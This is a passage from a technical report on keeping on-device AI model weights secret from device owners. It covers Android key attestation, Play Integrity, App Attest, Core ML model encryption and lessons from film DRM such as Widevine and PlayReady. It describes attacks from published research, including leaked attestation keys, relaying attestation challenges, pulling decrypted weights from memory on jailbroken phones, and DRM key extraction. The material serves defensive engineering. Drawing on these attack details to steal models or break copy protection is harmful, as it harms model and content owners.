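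This partial protection makes most sense on a board whose maker controls all the software. For example, NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* documentation for its Jetson boards includes a sample application for decrypting payloads. The protection is weak against a skilled owner who has plenty of time to attack the kernel.

To hide the weights from the kernel, the device has to decrypt and use them in isolated memory. Wang and colleagues' TZ-LLM restores the weights into secure-world memory and runs the model there.

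| Design | Data key after unwrapping | Plain weights | Can a compromised kernel copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App unwraps the data key | App memory | App memory | Yes |
| Android hardware imports the data key | Security hardware | App memory | Yes |
| TEE decrypts, normal-world program runs the model | Secure world | Kernel memory, open to the program | Yes |
| TEE decrypts and runs the model | Secure world | Secure-world memory | Not without a flaw in the secure world |

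### When an attacker can use the key

Binding works well against someone who has only the files. A person who intercepts the download, unpacks the app or copies the phone's storage gets an encrypted model and a wrapped data key, and neither works on another device unless a flaw in the keystore's code exposes the private key.

An attacker who controls the operating system can pose as the app and ask the hardware to unwrap the data key, without extracting the private key. Google concedes that keys that cannot leave the device "don't provide much security if an attacker can use them at will". Blessing and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that such an attacker can decrypt only data on the device and may be unable to reach data stored elsewhere.

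Keeping a private key in hardware protects a model less well if the hardware uses it to unwrap the model's data key and then returns that data key to the app. An attacker misusing a key that signs payments needs the hardware again for each new payment and loses access when the owner regains control. But an attacker who gets a data key unwrapped once has 32 bytes that decrypt the model on any computer, and every other copy too if all customers share the data key. Limiting the number of uses doesn't help if the attacker makes the first request, and later deleting the private key from the phone doesn't stop the attacker from using the data key.

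## Releasing the key only to a device that proves its state

An attacker who controls a phone's operating system needs only one unwrapped data key, so the server must reject a compromised phone before wrapping the key. The server uses attestation to do this, and how well attestation protects a model depends on what the phone's signed statement covers.

### Device, verifier and model provider

*RFC 9334*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a common vocabulary for these exchanges. The device is the attester, and its signed statement is evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with known good values. The model provider is the relying party, which uses the verifier's result to decide whether to release the key. The device's manufacturer is usually an endorser, which vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence.

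Birkholz and colleagues give the protection of a machine-learning model as one example use, and note that the attacker may be the customer.

The model provider can check the evidence itself or have another company, the verifier, do it. In the "passport" arrangement, the device sends its evidence to the verifier and passes the result to the provider. In the "background check" arrangement, the device sends its evidence to the provider, which forwards it to the verifier.

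An attestation statement covers only what the signing hardware has measured. For example, a phone can prove that it started genuine Android without proving anything about the program that will hold the weights.

### Android key attestation

1. The server sends the app a challenge, a random value that it has never used before.
2. The app asks Keystore for a new key pair and includes the challenge in the request.
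3. The security hardware creates the key pair and a certificate for the public key. The certificate contains the challenge, the key's properties and the phone's state. The hardware signs it with a separate attestation key.
4. Further certificates link the attestation key to a root key that belongs to Google. The app sends the whole chain to the server.
5. The server checks the chain. The app can't do this on the phone, because a compromised Android could fake the result.

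Google's *Key and ID attestation* describes the fields that the server then has to read:

- **Challenge.** It must match the one the server sent.
- **Security level.** The key may be in software, the TEE or Android StrongBox. Google rates the TEE as moderately resistant to direct hardware attack and Android StrongBox as highly resistant.
- **Key properties.** These include what the key may do and whether the hardware created it or imported it. The certificate lists separately which limits the hardware enforces and which it leaves to Android.
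- **Boot state.** "Verified" means that the phone started the maker's own software with the bootloader locked. "SelfSigned" means that the owner installed a different signing key, and "Unverified" means that the bootloader is unlocked.
- **Patch level.** Android, the chip and device makers' software, and the kernel image each have their own date.
- **App identity.** This is the app's name, version and signing certificate. The hardware can't check these for itself and copies what Android reports, so the field is worth little unless the boot state is good.

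The server must also read the attestation data from the right certificate. An attacker with a genuine hardware key can use it to sign an extra certificate containing false attestation data about a key held in software. Google therefore tells developers in *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* to trust only the attestation data nearest the root. Conference Intel's *Breaking Chains*, a summary of a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, reports that even a Google verification library could accept software keys as hardware-backed. In one deployment, bot traffic reportedly fell from 30% to 2% after a fix.

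Few apps use key attestation. Blessing and colleagues found that the Android apps they studied requested it for only 0.98% of their keys.

### Play Integrity and App Attest

Google also offers a ready-made verdict, Play Integrity, which uses key attestation internally. It tells the server whether the app is the version that Google Play distributes, and it grades the device. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three grades:

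- "Basic" means a physical Android device, which may have an unlocked bootloader.
- "Device" means a certified device with a locked bootloader and the maker's software.
- "Strong" adds a security update within the last year.

Play Integrity does not show where the developer's own key is stored. The ARA design in *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) puts the app's public key in a request field that Play Integrity returns in its verdict. This ties the key to a recognised app, but the private key could still be in ordinary memory. A developer who wants proof that it is held in secure hardware has to use key attestation as well.

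"Standard" requests to the Play Integrity API may use cached results, while "classic" ones recompute everything, according to Google's *Make a classic API request*. Classic requests suit a key release, which is rare and important. The default limit is 10,000 requests a day for the whole app, so releasing keys to a million customers would take 100 days unless Google raised the limit.

Apple's equivalent is App Attest. The app uses it to create a key pair, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of that app. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists what the server should check: the challenge, the app's identifier and version, and how the app reached the phone, for example through the App Store. The app signs later requests with the same key, and a counter must increase each time. The fields Apple lists do not include the phone's patch level.

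The App Attest key only signs, so it can't unwrap a model's data key. Germany's interior ministry (BMI) notes in *Establishing app integrity*, its guidance for a digital identity wallet, that iPhones have no general key attestation like Android's. A-SIT Plus, a security software company, suggests a workaround in which the app creates a second key pair and includes the public key in the data that App Attest signs. The server can then verify that a genuine app sent the public key, but it must trust the app to have created the key pair in the Secure Enclave.

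### What each check proves about the weights

| Check | The key | The app | The device | The isolated code that will hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | Where it is and what it may do | What Android reports | Boot state and patch levels | No |
| Play Integrity | No | Yes | One of three grades | No |
| App Attest | Its own signing key only | Yes | No patch level | No |
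| Attestation by a measured TEE | Yes | Not needed | Depends on the hardware | Yes |

The last row describes what a model provider wants. *Attestable Audits* (2025) gives an example, a design for running safety benchmarks on a developer's secret model. The TEE starts, creates a key pair, and signs the public key together with a measurement of the software it booted. The developer checks the measurement and encrypts the model for that key. The private key exists only inside the measured software, so no other program can decrypt the model.

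Phones seldom offer outside developers this kind of proof. Most developers can't install a trusted application, and the three ordinary checks cover an app that runs under the phone's main operating system. A device maker could provide this proof by building a check into its own secure world. A realm can also attest the software it started with.

### A release protocol for an Android app

1. The server sends a random 32-byte challenge c, which expires after five minutes and works only once.
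2. The app has the security hardware create a new key pair for key agreement, with c as the attestation challenge. The public key is D.
3. The app requests a classic Play Integrity verdict and puts SHA-256(c, D), a hash of both values, in the request. It sends the verdict and the certificate chain to the server.
4. The server checks the chain, the revocation list and every field above, and takes D from the certificate it has just checked.
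5. The server checks that the verdict contains the right hash, the right app and an acceptable grade.
6. The server wraps the data key for D, records which account received it and marks c as used.

Each check blocks a different attack.

| If the server doesn't check... | An attacker can... |
|---|---|
| the signatures up to Google's root | invent the whole statement |
| revocation | sign a false statement with a leaked attestation key |
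| that the attestation data is the set nearest the root | use a real hardware key to vouch for a software key |
| the challenge | send an old statement from before the phone was compromised |
| the security level and the key's origin | keep a copy of the private key and unwrap the data key on any computer |
| the boot state | run a modified Android that reads the app's memory |
| the patch level | use a phone with a published flaw |
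| the app's identity | request the data key from an app of their own |
| that D came from the certificate | send a valid certificate with a different public key |

Wrapping the data key for D also makes an intercepted statement less useful, because anyone who resends it receives a wrapped key that only the original phone can unwrap.

### Leaked attestation keys

The protocol fails if an attacker has an attestation key. The attacker can create D in software, sign a statement about it that passes verification, and unwrap the data key without a phone.

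Such keys have leaked repeatedly. Phone makers traditionally installed them at the factory and put the same key in a whole batch of phones so that it wouldn't identify any one owner. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, some makers or their suppliers failed to encrypt the files that carried the keys. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) reports that some keys leaked from firmware packages and others through flaws in a phone's TEE.

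Google publishes a list of revoked keys and typically adds a leaked key within several days of discovering it. It may wait longer if the revocation would affect many phones, because honest owners of phones in the same batch would also fail the check. A-SIT Plus thinks leaks do little harm to most services, since criminals who want to reach many victims have cheaper methods. It makes an exception for services that use attestation to control access when the attacker controls the device. A service that releases model keys falls into this category. Revocation after a few days may also come too late, because a thief needs the model key released only once.

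Remote key provisioning is the more lasting remedy. The phone creates its own key pair and the factory records only the public key, so there is no factory file of private keys to leak. A server later recognises the phone and issues it short-lived certificates over the internet. Google can revoke a single phone's key without affecting others. The certificates also contain a rough count of how many certificates the phone has received in the last 30 days, which helps a server spot abuse.

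Android 12 introduced remote key provisioning. Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether Android 15 made it compulsory, but phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. A cautious provider could release its most valuable model only to phones with remotely provisioned keys, but this would exclude many older phones.

In February 2026 Google also began using a new root key. Since 10 April 2026, phones with remote provisioning have used only the new root, as Bayton's *key attestation root certificate change* confirms. Older phones with factory keys stay on the old one, so a server needs both roots. A server with only the old root rejects genuine phones that use remote provisioning.

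### Relaying the challenge to another phone

A modified phone can relay the server's challenge to another device that will answer it correctly. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting client apps, distinguishes this relay attack from replay, in which an attacker resends old evidence. A fresh challenge stops replay but not relaying, because the other device answers the current challenge.

Guardsquare, which sells app protection, reports that phone-rooting communities have built tools that relay attestation requests to another phone. Some use a remote phone with a leaked attestation key, which hides the key from the people who maintain revocation lists. Others use a phone with a boot software flaw that lets it run a modified system while its hardware reports a locked bootloader. Remote provisioning stops only the tools that depend on leaked keys.

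Relaying helps an attacker less against a key release than against a yes-or-no check, because only the remote phone can unwrap the data key. But if the attacker has modified that phone's system, the phone can unwrap the key and send it anywhere.

Guardsquare recommends watching for patterns, such as one maker's factory key turning up on another maker's phone, or one remotely provisioned key on several different phones. This should work against a tool with many users but probably won't catch a thief who makes one careful request.

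### Compromise after the check

Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. On a phone, even new evidence would look normal after a kernel exploit, because secure boot doesn't detect exploits that happen after startup and the boot state stays "Verified".

Repeating the check whenever the app loads the model catches a phone that has missed updates, but not one with a running exploit. It also can't take back a data key that the phone has already unwrapped. When the weights end up in ordinary memory, attestation requires a thief to have a working exploit for a recently patched phone, not just any rooted phone. This makes theft harder, but a skilled owner may still manage it.

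### The cost of refusing phones

Strict rules exclude some paying customers. Google estimated that requiring an update within the last year would cut "strong" verdicts by about 14.5% on average, with variation between apps. Many owners of the affected phones can't update because the maker has stopped issuing updates. As a compromise, the German guidance requires "strong" on Android 13 and later but accepts "device" on Android 9 to 12. If the same rule protected a model, an attacker could buy an older phone to face the weaker check.

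A phone whose owner has installed another operating system fails the "device" grade, even if that system is well maintained. Key attestation is more flexible because it includes a hash of the key that verified the system at boot, so a provider can choose to accept the key hashes of particular systems it trusts. Key attestation also works on phones without Google's services, which Play Integrity requires. For phones it still refuses, a provider could offer a less valuable model or run the model on a server.

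### Checking that only an approved model runs

Attestation can also protect a device from the wrong model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed *AttestLLM* to stop resellers from replacing a phone's built-in language model with an unauthorised one, rather than to keep weights secret. The model runs in the normal world, where the kernel can read it, and they assume the operating system is trustworthy.

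The device maker adjusts the weights slightly to embed a watermark of about 20 bits in each layer. The watermark can be read only by running certain secret inputs through the layer. While the phone generates text, a protected virtual machine periodically copies a few randomly chosen layers, runs the secret inputs through them and reads the bits. Every bit must match, because even unmarked models matched 55.5% to 81.3% of the bits. If a layer fails this check, the system blocks the model and resets the device.

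Zhang and colleagues tested models with one billion to 15 billion weights on an eight-core Arm processor and gave the virtual machine 512 MB of memory. With a check after every 100 tokens (short pieces of text), generation took 8.3% longer at 8 bits per weight and 9.3% longer at 4 bits. Running the whole model piece by piece in the secure world took 626.3% longer at 8 bits and 472.8% longer at 4 bits. The watermark barely affected output quality.

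The security depends on how many layers an attacker changes. If a model has L layers, the attacker changes t of them and each check samples k, the chance of escaping r checks is

(C(L − t, k) / C(L, k))^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a 36-layer model with four altered layers and four sampled each time, an attacker escapes one check 61% of the time, but escapes ten checks, or 1,000 tokens, only 0.7% of the time. By the same formula, an attacker who alters a single layer escapes all ten about 31% of the time.

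## Using the model encryption that a platform provides

Releasing a model key safely takes a server, certificate checks and decryption code, which the developer has to write and maintain. Apple does most of this work for apps that use Core ML, its framework for running models on its devices. Apple added model encryption to Core ML in 2020, and developers can turn it on with a key file and one setting. The feature protects the model file well, but the unencrypted weights are in ordinary memory while the model runs.

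### What the developer does

Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), a talk for developers, goes through the steps:

1. The developer opens the model in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and asks for an encryption key. Xcode ties the key to the developer's team account.
2. Apple's server generates the key, keeps it and sends a copy to Xcode, which saves it in a file next to the model.
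3. The developer tells Xcode to encrypt the model when it builds the app. According to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, this takes a compiler flag followed by the location of the key file.
4. The app calls the usual function for loading a model, and Core ML handles the decryption.

Xcode encrypts the compiled model, which is the version that Core ML runs. Compiling alone hides little. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) describes a converter that turned 155 compiled models from Apple's operating systems into files that standard tools can load. Apple seems not to mind much if people read its smaller models. The team found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 model files it collected, although a stricter test would exclude some of these.

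Anyone with the developer's key file can decrypt every customer's copy of the model. Apple suggests storing the file in the team's secure key repository. Xcode saves the key file beside the model, so a developer who shares the whole project folder could give away the key by accident.

### What the phone does

The first time the app loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple's server and stores it on the phone. Core ML then decrypts the model into memory, while the file in storage stays encrypted. Later loads use the stored key and need no network connection.

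This works whether the model ships with the app or is downloaded later. Apple used to host such downloads, but its *MLModelCollection* lists that service only up to iOS 17.4. A deprecation note in the .NET version, also called *MLModelCollection*, points developers to Background Assets, Apple's general download system, or to ordinary web downloads.

Developers give up some control for this convenience. With their own key server, they could refuse phones with an unlocked bootloader or an old security patch, but the steps Apple describes include no way to do this. Apple's server may run its own checks, but little is known about them. Pastuszak (2026) reverse-engineered Core ML in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* and found that the phone's request includes a key identifier, the model's name and the team's identifier. Apple has heavily obfuscated the code that builds the request, deliberately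 making it hard to follow.

### What protects the key and the weights

Pastuszak found that Xcode encrypts the model with AES-128. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, downloads the key and decrypts the model on the phone. The code that stores and retrieves the key is obfuscated, and Pastuszak could not extract the key.

In its talk, Apple says only that the operating system "securely stores" the key. Neither the talk nor Pastuszak's analysis mentions the Secure Enclave, so they don't support the claim on some websites that the key never leaves it. The Secure Enclave may still help to protect the stored key, but it wouldn't protect the decrypted weights.

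Apple says the decrypted model "only exists in memory", and its kernel code suggests how this works. The kernel source that Apple published around 2020 contains a component for encrypted programs. When a program needs a page of an encrypted file, the kernel reads the encrypted page, decrypts it into main memory and never writes the decrypted page back to storage. Although the comments in the code mention programs and not models, Core ML probably uses the same mechanism. In *Encrypted CoreML model load fails with vague error*, a 2021 discussion on Apple's developer forum, the error message includes mremap_encrypted, a kernel function that maps encrypted files into memory.

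If so, the decrypted weights are in main memory under the control of the iPhone's kernel, and an attacker doesn't need the key to get them. lifr0m's published tool, *mlmodel-decrypt*, recovers encrypted Core ML models from a running app. The attacker needs a phone where they can install software that inspects other apps, which usually means a jailbroken iPhone, one whose owner has removed Apple's restrictions. lifr0m tested the tool on iOS 15.8.3 and warns that it depends on particular versions of Apple's frameworks, so it may not work on a current iPhone without changes.

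Instead of extracting the weights, Pastuszak attached a debugger to the running app and could then send the model any input and read its prediction. An attacker could use the same access to run someone else's model for free, or to collect predictions for training an imitation.

These results fit research from before Apple introduced the feature. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined mobile apps that protected their models with other methods. The researchers triggered the machine-learning functions of 29 apps and took decrypted models from the memory of 18. Another 347 apps used the same models and protection. Some apps also failed to erase the decrypted model after using it, which gave an attacker more time to copy it.

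### When an encrypted model will not load

The feature can also stop honest customers from using the model, because a phone that is offline at the first load can't fetch the key. The accepted answer in *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access* recommends loading the model as soon as the customer first opens the app, when the phone probably still has the connection it used for the download. The app should also tell the customer if the key request fails. A developer could include an unencrypted backup model, but only one they wouldn't mind someone copying.

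The app also depends on Apple's key server. In July 2025 the server began returning a response to some apps that it had no record of their keys. One developer, in *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, considered generating a new key but realised that existing customers would still have to update the app. Another team said all its users had the problem and it disappeared the next day. Apple had said that a phone would never need to fetch the same key twice, so either the stored keys did not always survive or "all users" was an exaggeration.

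A longer-running problem produces error −42905, which means that Core ML could not set up decryption:

- In April 2021, a developer whose app had ten encrypted models reported that it crashed after six or seven launches.
- In June 2022, another developer loaded one model repeatedly after restarting a phone. The first 99 loads worked and the 100th failed. The accepted answer in *CoreML model decryption fails after repeatedly loading the same model (iOS)* explained that iOS limits how many decryption sessions an app can have open. The developer's code was keeping old models in memory, and releasing them solved the problem.
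- In June 2026, developers in *Encrypted CoreML model load failed with error* still saw the error after launching an app, loading the model and force-closing the app a few hundred times. Reinstalling the app helped for a while, and restarting the phone helped for longer.

The errors reported in 2026 are harder to blame on the app. One developer found that the error went away if the app released the model before closing. But iOS can kill an app without warning, such as when memory runs short, before the app can release anything. The developer concluded that iOS does not close the decryption session on its own. This seems likely, since restarting the phone helps, but Apple had not confirmed it in the thread.

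Encrypted models have had other compatibility problems. In 2021 several developers could not load them from a framework, a package of code that one company supplies for use in another company's app. This is a serious limitation for a business that licenses models to app makers, though some developers got around it by moving the model into the main app. Another developer's encrypted model loaded on newer Macs with Apple's own chips but not on an Intel MacBook.

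### Apps that decrypt their own models

A developer can avoid Apple's key server by encrypting the model independently and decrypting it inside the app, but Core ML makes this awkward. In June 2026 a developer described such a design in *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*. The app fetched a key from the developer's server, kept it in the keychain, decrypted the model with AES-GCM and loaded it directly from memory, so the unencrypted weights never reached storage.

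The predictions were correct, but each was "drastically slower" than with the same model compiled on disk. The developer ran both versions on the same device with the same settings but gave no timings. The app also had to keep its own decrypted copy of the weights in memory while the model was loaded, because discarding it led to crashes or meaningless output. The faster alternative was to write the decrypted model to a temporary folder, compile it there and delete the files afterwards. That briefly leaves the unencrypted weights in storage, where an attacker who controls the phone can copy them without searching through memory.

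This is one developer's experience with one model, so others should measure the difference themselves. If it is typical, Apple's encryption has an advantage over encryption that developers write themselves, because the file stays encrypted and the app can still run the compiled model.

### Apple's move to Core AI

In June 2026 Apple announced Core AI, which InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) describes as the official successor to Core ML. Apple's engineers said in *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026) that everyone working with neural networks should now use Core AI. They expect Core ML to remain for older kinds of model, such as decision trees.

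Before moving from Core ML to Core AI, developers should check that they can still encrypt their models. The main page of Apple's *Core AI* documentation lists topics such as loading, caching and debugging, but none about encryption or keys. Staying with Core ML for its encryption may mean a slower app. On Apple's forum page *Posts under Core AI subtopic*, one team reported that its image generator ran 1.4 to 1.6 times faster on an iPhone 17 Pro and an M1 iPad Pro after the team moved it to Core AI.

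Core AI also caches a version of each model prepared for the device. The same team found that one of these caches remained after they deleted the app. A developer who adds encryption to a Core AI app should check whether the cache contains readable weights, because encrypting the original file would protect little if it does.

### Delivering a model on Android

According to Google's *ML Kit AutoML Vision Edge migration guide*, Android developers can include a model in their app or host it on Firebase, Google's service for app developers. Hosting lets a developer replace the model without updating the app, but it doesn't by itself keep the phone's owner from reading the file.

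On Android, a developer can encrypt the model and build the key delivery from Android Keystore, key attestation and Play Integrity. This takes far more work than using Apple's compiler flag but lets the developer decide which phones get the key. The decrypted weights are as exposed as they are on an iPhone.

Android also has AICore, which lets apps share a language model that the operating system manages. An app that uses the shared model has no weights of its own to protect. But competitors can build the same features with the same model, so AICore doesn't help a company whose product is the model itself.

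### A test for buyers

A company choosing a model-protection feature can start by asking where the decrypted weights are while the model runs, and who can read that memory. For Core ML encryption, the answers give this result against the five attackers from another app up to a published break, plus someone who has only the app's files:

| Attacker | Does Core ML encryption keep the weights safe? |
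|---|---|
| Someone who unpacks the app on a computer | Yes, unless the developer's key file leaks |
| Another app on the phone | Yes, though iOS already keeps apps apart |
| Malware that controls the kernel | No, it can read the weights in memory |
| An owner who jailbreaks the phone | No, and a public tool has done this on an older iOS version |
| An owner with laboratory equipment | It adds no protection for weights in memory |
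| A group that publishes a break for a whole chip family | No, if the break gives control of the kernel |

The company can also ask the supplier to demonstrate the feature on a jailbroken or rooted phone. If the app still receives the key and runs the model there, the protection depends on how well the supplier has hidden the weights in memory. That may be enough for a small image classifier that a competitor would copy only if copying were easy. For a model worth weeks of a skilled attacker's time, the company needs a design that prevents the kernel from reading the weights.

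## What copy protection for films shows about protecting models

Film companies have had the model developer's problem for much longer. A streaming service sends films to devices its customers control, and each device has to play them without letting its owner keep a copy. Digital rights management (DRM), the technology for doing this, is the largest deployed attempt to keep data secret from the owner of the device that uses it. Google's Widevine, the most widespread system, runs on an estimated five billion or more devices, according to *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022).

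In *WideLeak*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque note that a film pirate has full control of the device and doesn't care which device the film comes from, since every device plays the same film. A model thief also controls the device and can pick the weakest phone that the developer supports.

### From a factory credential to the screen

Google doesn't publish Widevine's design, so Patat and colleagues reverse-engineered it on four Android phones. They found a chain of keys in which each key protects the next:

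1. At the factory, the phone maker installs a 128-byte credential called a keybox. It contains a device identifier and a 16-byte secret key.
2. Before the phone plays its first protected film, it uses the keybox to obtain an RSA-2048 private key from a provisioning server. It encrypts this key for storage with another key that is unique to the device.
3. The phone sends a licence request for a particular film, signed with the RSA key. The request contains details of the device and a fresh random number to prevent replay.
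4. The licence server replies with a session key that only this phone's RSA key can decrypt. The phone uses the session key to recover the content key, a 16-byte AES key that decrypts the film. The server attaches a time limit and a list of permitted uses to each content key.
5. The phone decrypts the film, decodes it and displays it.

The content key does the same job as a model's data key. The streaming apps the team tested gave every subscriber the same content key for a given film.

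Widevine's security levels differ in where these steps happen. At level L1, the secure world handles both the keys and the decrypted video. Android passes in encrypted data, and the decrypted frames travel to the decoder and the display through memory that Android can't read, an arrangement called a protected video path. If the owner connects a television, a separate system called HDCP encrypts the signal on the cable.

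Level L3 does everything in ordinary software and relies on obfuscation to hide the keys. Old phones use it, as do some phones that their owners have tampered with. Widevine limits L3 devices to video below high definition. L2, which the security firm Neodyme describes as protecting the keys but not the decrypted video, doesn't exist on Android.

On this scale, Apple's Core ML encryption is closer to L3 than to L1, because the decrypted weights are in ordinary memory. A model developer who wants the equivalent of L1 has to get a trusted application onto the phone. Google managed this for Widevine, but it owns Android, and few model developers have that much influence over phone makers.

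### What attackers obtained from Widevine

Patat and colleagues recovered the L3 keybox from a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone that no longer received updates. With the keybox, they could work out every later key in the chain. They then tried the phone with ten streaming apps. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to set it up, but the other seven still served it. The researchers obtained unprotected films from six of those seven, including Netflix and Hulu, but not from Amazon, which used its own protection on L3 phones.

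The best copies had a resolution of only 960 × 540. The services encrypt each resolution with a different key and had not sent the high-definition keys to an L3 phone, so breaking the phone did not reveal them.

Netflix, myCanal and Salto didn't encrypt their soundtracks. Anyone with a link to a Netflix soundtrack could download it for about 12 hours without an account, and Netflix didn't know this until the researchers reported it. A model developer could make the same mistake by encrypting the main weights but leaving a valuable add-on, such as fine-tuned weights, in an ordinary file.

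Google patched the L3 flaw, but a patch doesn't help phones that no longer get updates. *Revisiting Widevine L3*, presented at the hack.lu conference in October 2025, describes another break of an old L3 version.

L1 is harder to break, but researchers have done it. In *Wideshears* (2021), Zhao exploited flaws in Widevine's trusted application on a Pixel 4 XL to take data from the secure storage of Qualcomm's TEE. The attack needed the privileges of an Android media service, which an owner with a rooted phone can get. Patat and colleagues report that Zhao recovered the L1 keybox but did not show how to decrypt films with it. Their reconstruction of the key chain works for both levels, so getting from the keybox to decrypted films was probably not a large step.

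### PlayReady and the leaked certificates

Microsoft's PlayReady is Widevine's main rival on Windows and television boxes. In 2022, Security Explorations reported in *Microsoft PlayReady security research* that a fake device identity gave it complete access to the library of more than 18,000 films held by CANAL+, a television operator. According to Security Explorations, Microsoft agreed that the television box's certificate was compromised but chose not to revoke it immediately because it saw no sign of large-scale piracy. Security Explorations objected that nobody could know how much had been copied, since CANAL+ did not watermark its films.

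Microsoft revoked the certificate in August 2024. According to Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*, the lab got its tool working again in less than an hour by using an identity from a Windows PC. The CANAL+ server accepted this identity because the certificates of both kinds of PlayReady device lead back to the same root key. Revoking one credential achieves little if an attacker can easily obtain another that the server will accept. A model provider can avoid this mistake by accepting only the kinds of device it means to support.

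The lab also extracted content keys from PlayReady's software version on Windows 10 and 11 and used them to decrypt high-definition films. Some PCs have a hardware version of PlayReady, but users could turn it off, and every service tested still played films. The lab found the same weakness in Windows 10 with the April 2026 security update. A developer who protects a model with hardware on some devices and software on others has to check that a device with hardware protection can't get the software-protected version.

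Hardware-level credentials have leaked too. In July 2025, TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* reported that someone had published PlayReady certificates on GitHub. Some were for SL2000, the software level, and others for SL3000, the hardware level that protects 4K films. Microsoft had the SL3000 certificates removed and confirmed in its takedown notice that they were part of PlayReady, but the SL2000 list was still online when the article appeared. Amazon suspended customers who used leaked certificates.

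The article doesn't explain how the certificates leaked, so the leak is weaker evidence about the hardware than Zhao's work is. But it had the same consequence as a leaked attestation key, which lets an attacker pose as secure hardware. The evidence since 2021 doesn't support the belief that hardware-backed DRM is unbreakable, which slides by Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues (2026) list among the industry's assumptions.

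### How the film industry lives with breaks

Widevine-protected films and shows end up on pirate sites "almost without exception", according to TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub*. Streaming services continue to offer them and try to limit the damage from piracy.

Providers of film copy protection can revoke compromised devices, so that the licence server stops sending them keys. The DRM provider Axinom added separate error codes for temporary and permanent revocation to its Widevine service in February 2026. Revocation also shuts out honest customers, which is probably why seven of the ten apps in the WideLeak tests still served a phone that Widevine had revoked. CANAL+ went further and reportedly shut down its film service on several older television boxes in 2023.

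DRM companies also replace their software and force customers to upgrade. A new Widevine module for web browsers reached ordinary Chrome users from 28 October 2025, and according to Axinom's *DRM Announcements*, all earlier modules would stop working on 20 January 2026. An attack that worked only on the old version would therefore be usable for less than three months after the new one began reaching users.

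The resolution limits keep the most valuable copies away from the least secure devices. According to Microsoft's *PlayReady Hardware DRM*, the company introduced SL3000 for 4K films and for "early window" films, which are new releases. A film earns much of its money soon after release, so protection that holds for a few months can be worth paying for even if it fails later.

Companies also use the law. GitHub received 645 complaints in 2025 about tools for getting around protection, over 40% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*.

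People in the business disagree about how well copy protection works. Enders Analysis' *Video piracy* (2025) says Google's and Microsoft's DRM systems are "in steep decline" and that theft of video is growing. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights report* found a 14.2% fall in piracy that year, but across publishing as well as video. Piracy also depends on prices and on how easy legal copies are to find, so neither trend is a good measure of how well the encryption works.

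### Why the video path can't simply carry a model

A phone that protects 4K films can't protect a language model in the same way, because the model needs far more memory. A 4K frame takes about 12 MB in a common format, and the decoder keeps only a few frames at a time. A model like Llama-3-8B has 8 GB of weights, the size of about 640 frames, and the phone normally uses all the weights to generate each token.

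The decoder also does one fixed job according to a published video standard, and streaming companies don't need to load their own programs into it. A model needs a programmable processor, which protected code has to share with ordinary apps. Managing that sharing safely adds software to the TCB.

A leak is also more serious for a model company. A streaming service that loses one film still has thousands of others to sell, but a start-up may have only one model. A film pirate gets only a copy of the film, whereas someone who steals a model can fine-tune its weights and build new products on them.

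### Copying the output

Film companies have a harder time protecting output than model owners do, because what the customer sees is the thing the companies are trying to protect. Even if the video path is perfectly secure, someone can point a camera at the screen. Pirates on desktop computers don't need to film the screen, because Roudot and Sabt, in *Defective by Design*, presented an attack in August 2026 that turns Widevine-protected films into ordinary playable files on Windows and Linux. They found that when Widevine returns decoded frames, the attacker can compress them again with negligible loss of quality. In one common configuration, Widevine returns the decrypted video before decoding, so the attacker doesn't need to recompress it.

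A model's answers don't contain its weights, so an imitator has to train another network on many answers. Someone can record a film by watching it once, but one conversation with a language model is of little use to an imitator. Hardware that hides the weights therefore gives a model company protection that the video path can't give a film studio. That protection is worth less if a competitor would be satisfied with an imitation.

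### Which film practices suit models

| Film practice | Counterpart for a model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke compromised devices | Refuse them new keys | Well for the next release; a thief keeps any weights already copied |
| Force software upgrades | Require a current app before releasing a key | Well, if the phone has to go online |
| Send weak devices a lower resolution | Send them a smaller model | Well, if the smaller model is much less valuable |
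| Let licences expire | Put a time limit on the key | Poorly, once an attacker has the key |
| Watermark copies to trace a leak | Mark each customer's weights | Partly; customers need different files, and the mark works only after a leak |
| Accept piracy of older films | Accept theft of older models | Depends on how soon a better model replaces them |

Sending a smaller model to devices with weak protection seems the most useful practice to borrow. The smaller model needs its own data key, just as each film resolution does. It also has to be substantially less capable. A copy of the same weights stored at 4 bits instead of 8 often works nearly as well, so a thief who took it would lose little, unlike one who took a low-resolution copy of a film.

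Time limits on licences have not protected films well. Security Explorations found that Netflix licences lasted 10 hours and HBO Max licences 6 hours, but the services issued the same content keys again weeks later, so anyone who had extracted a key could go on using it. In *Narrowbeer*, Roudot and Sabt (2025) also created Widevine licences on desktop computers. These licences never expired, and people without a subscription could reuse them. A developer who rents out a model for a month would have the same problem if someone stole the data key.

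An attack called DeCENC, published in the hacker magazine Phrack, decrypts films in the common streaming format without direct knowledge of the key. It exploits the lack of an authentication tag in the format's usual encryption, which lets altered files go unnoticed. Model developers can avoid this weakness by adding a tag to each segment of the encrypted model, as STREAM and Tink do.

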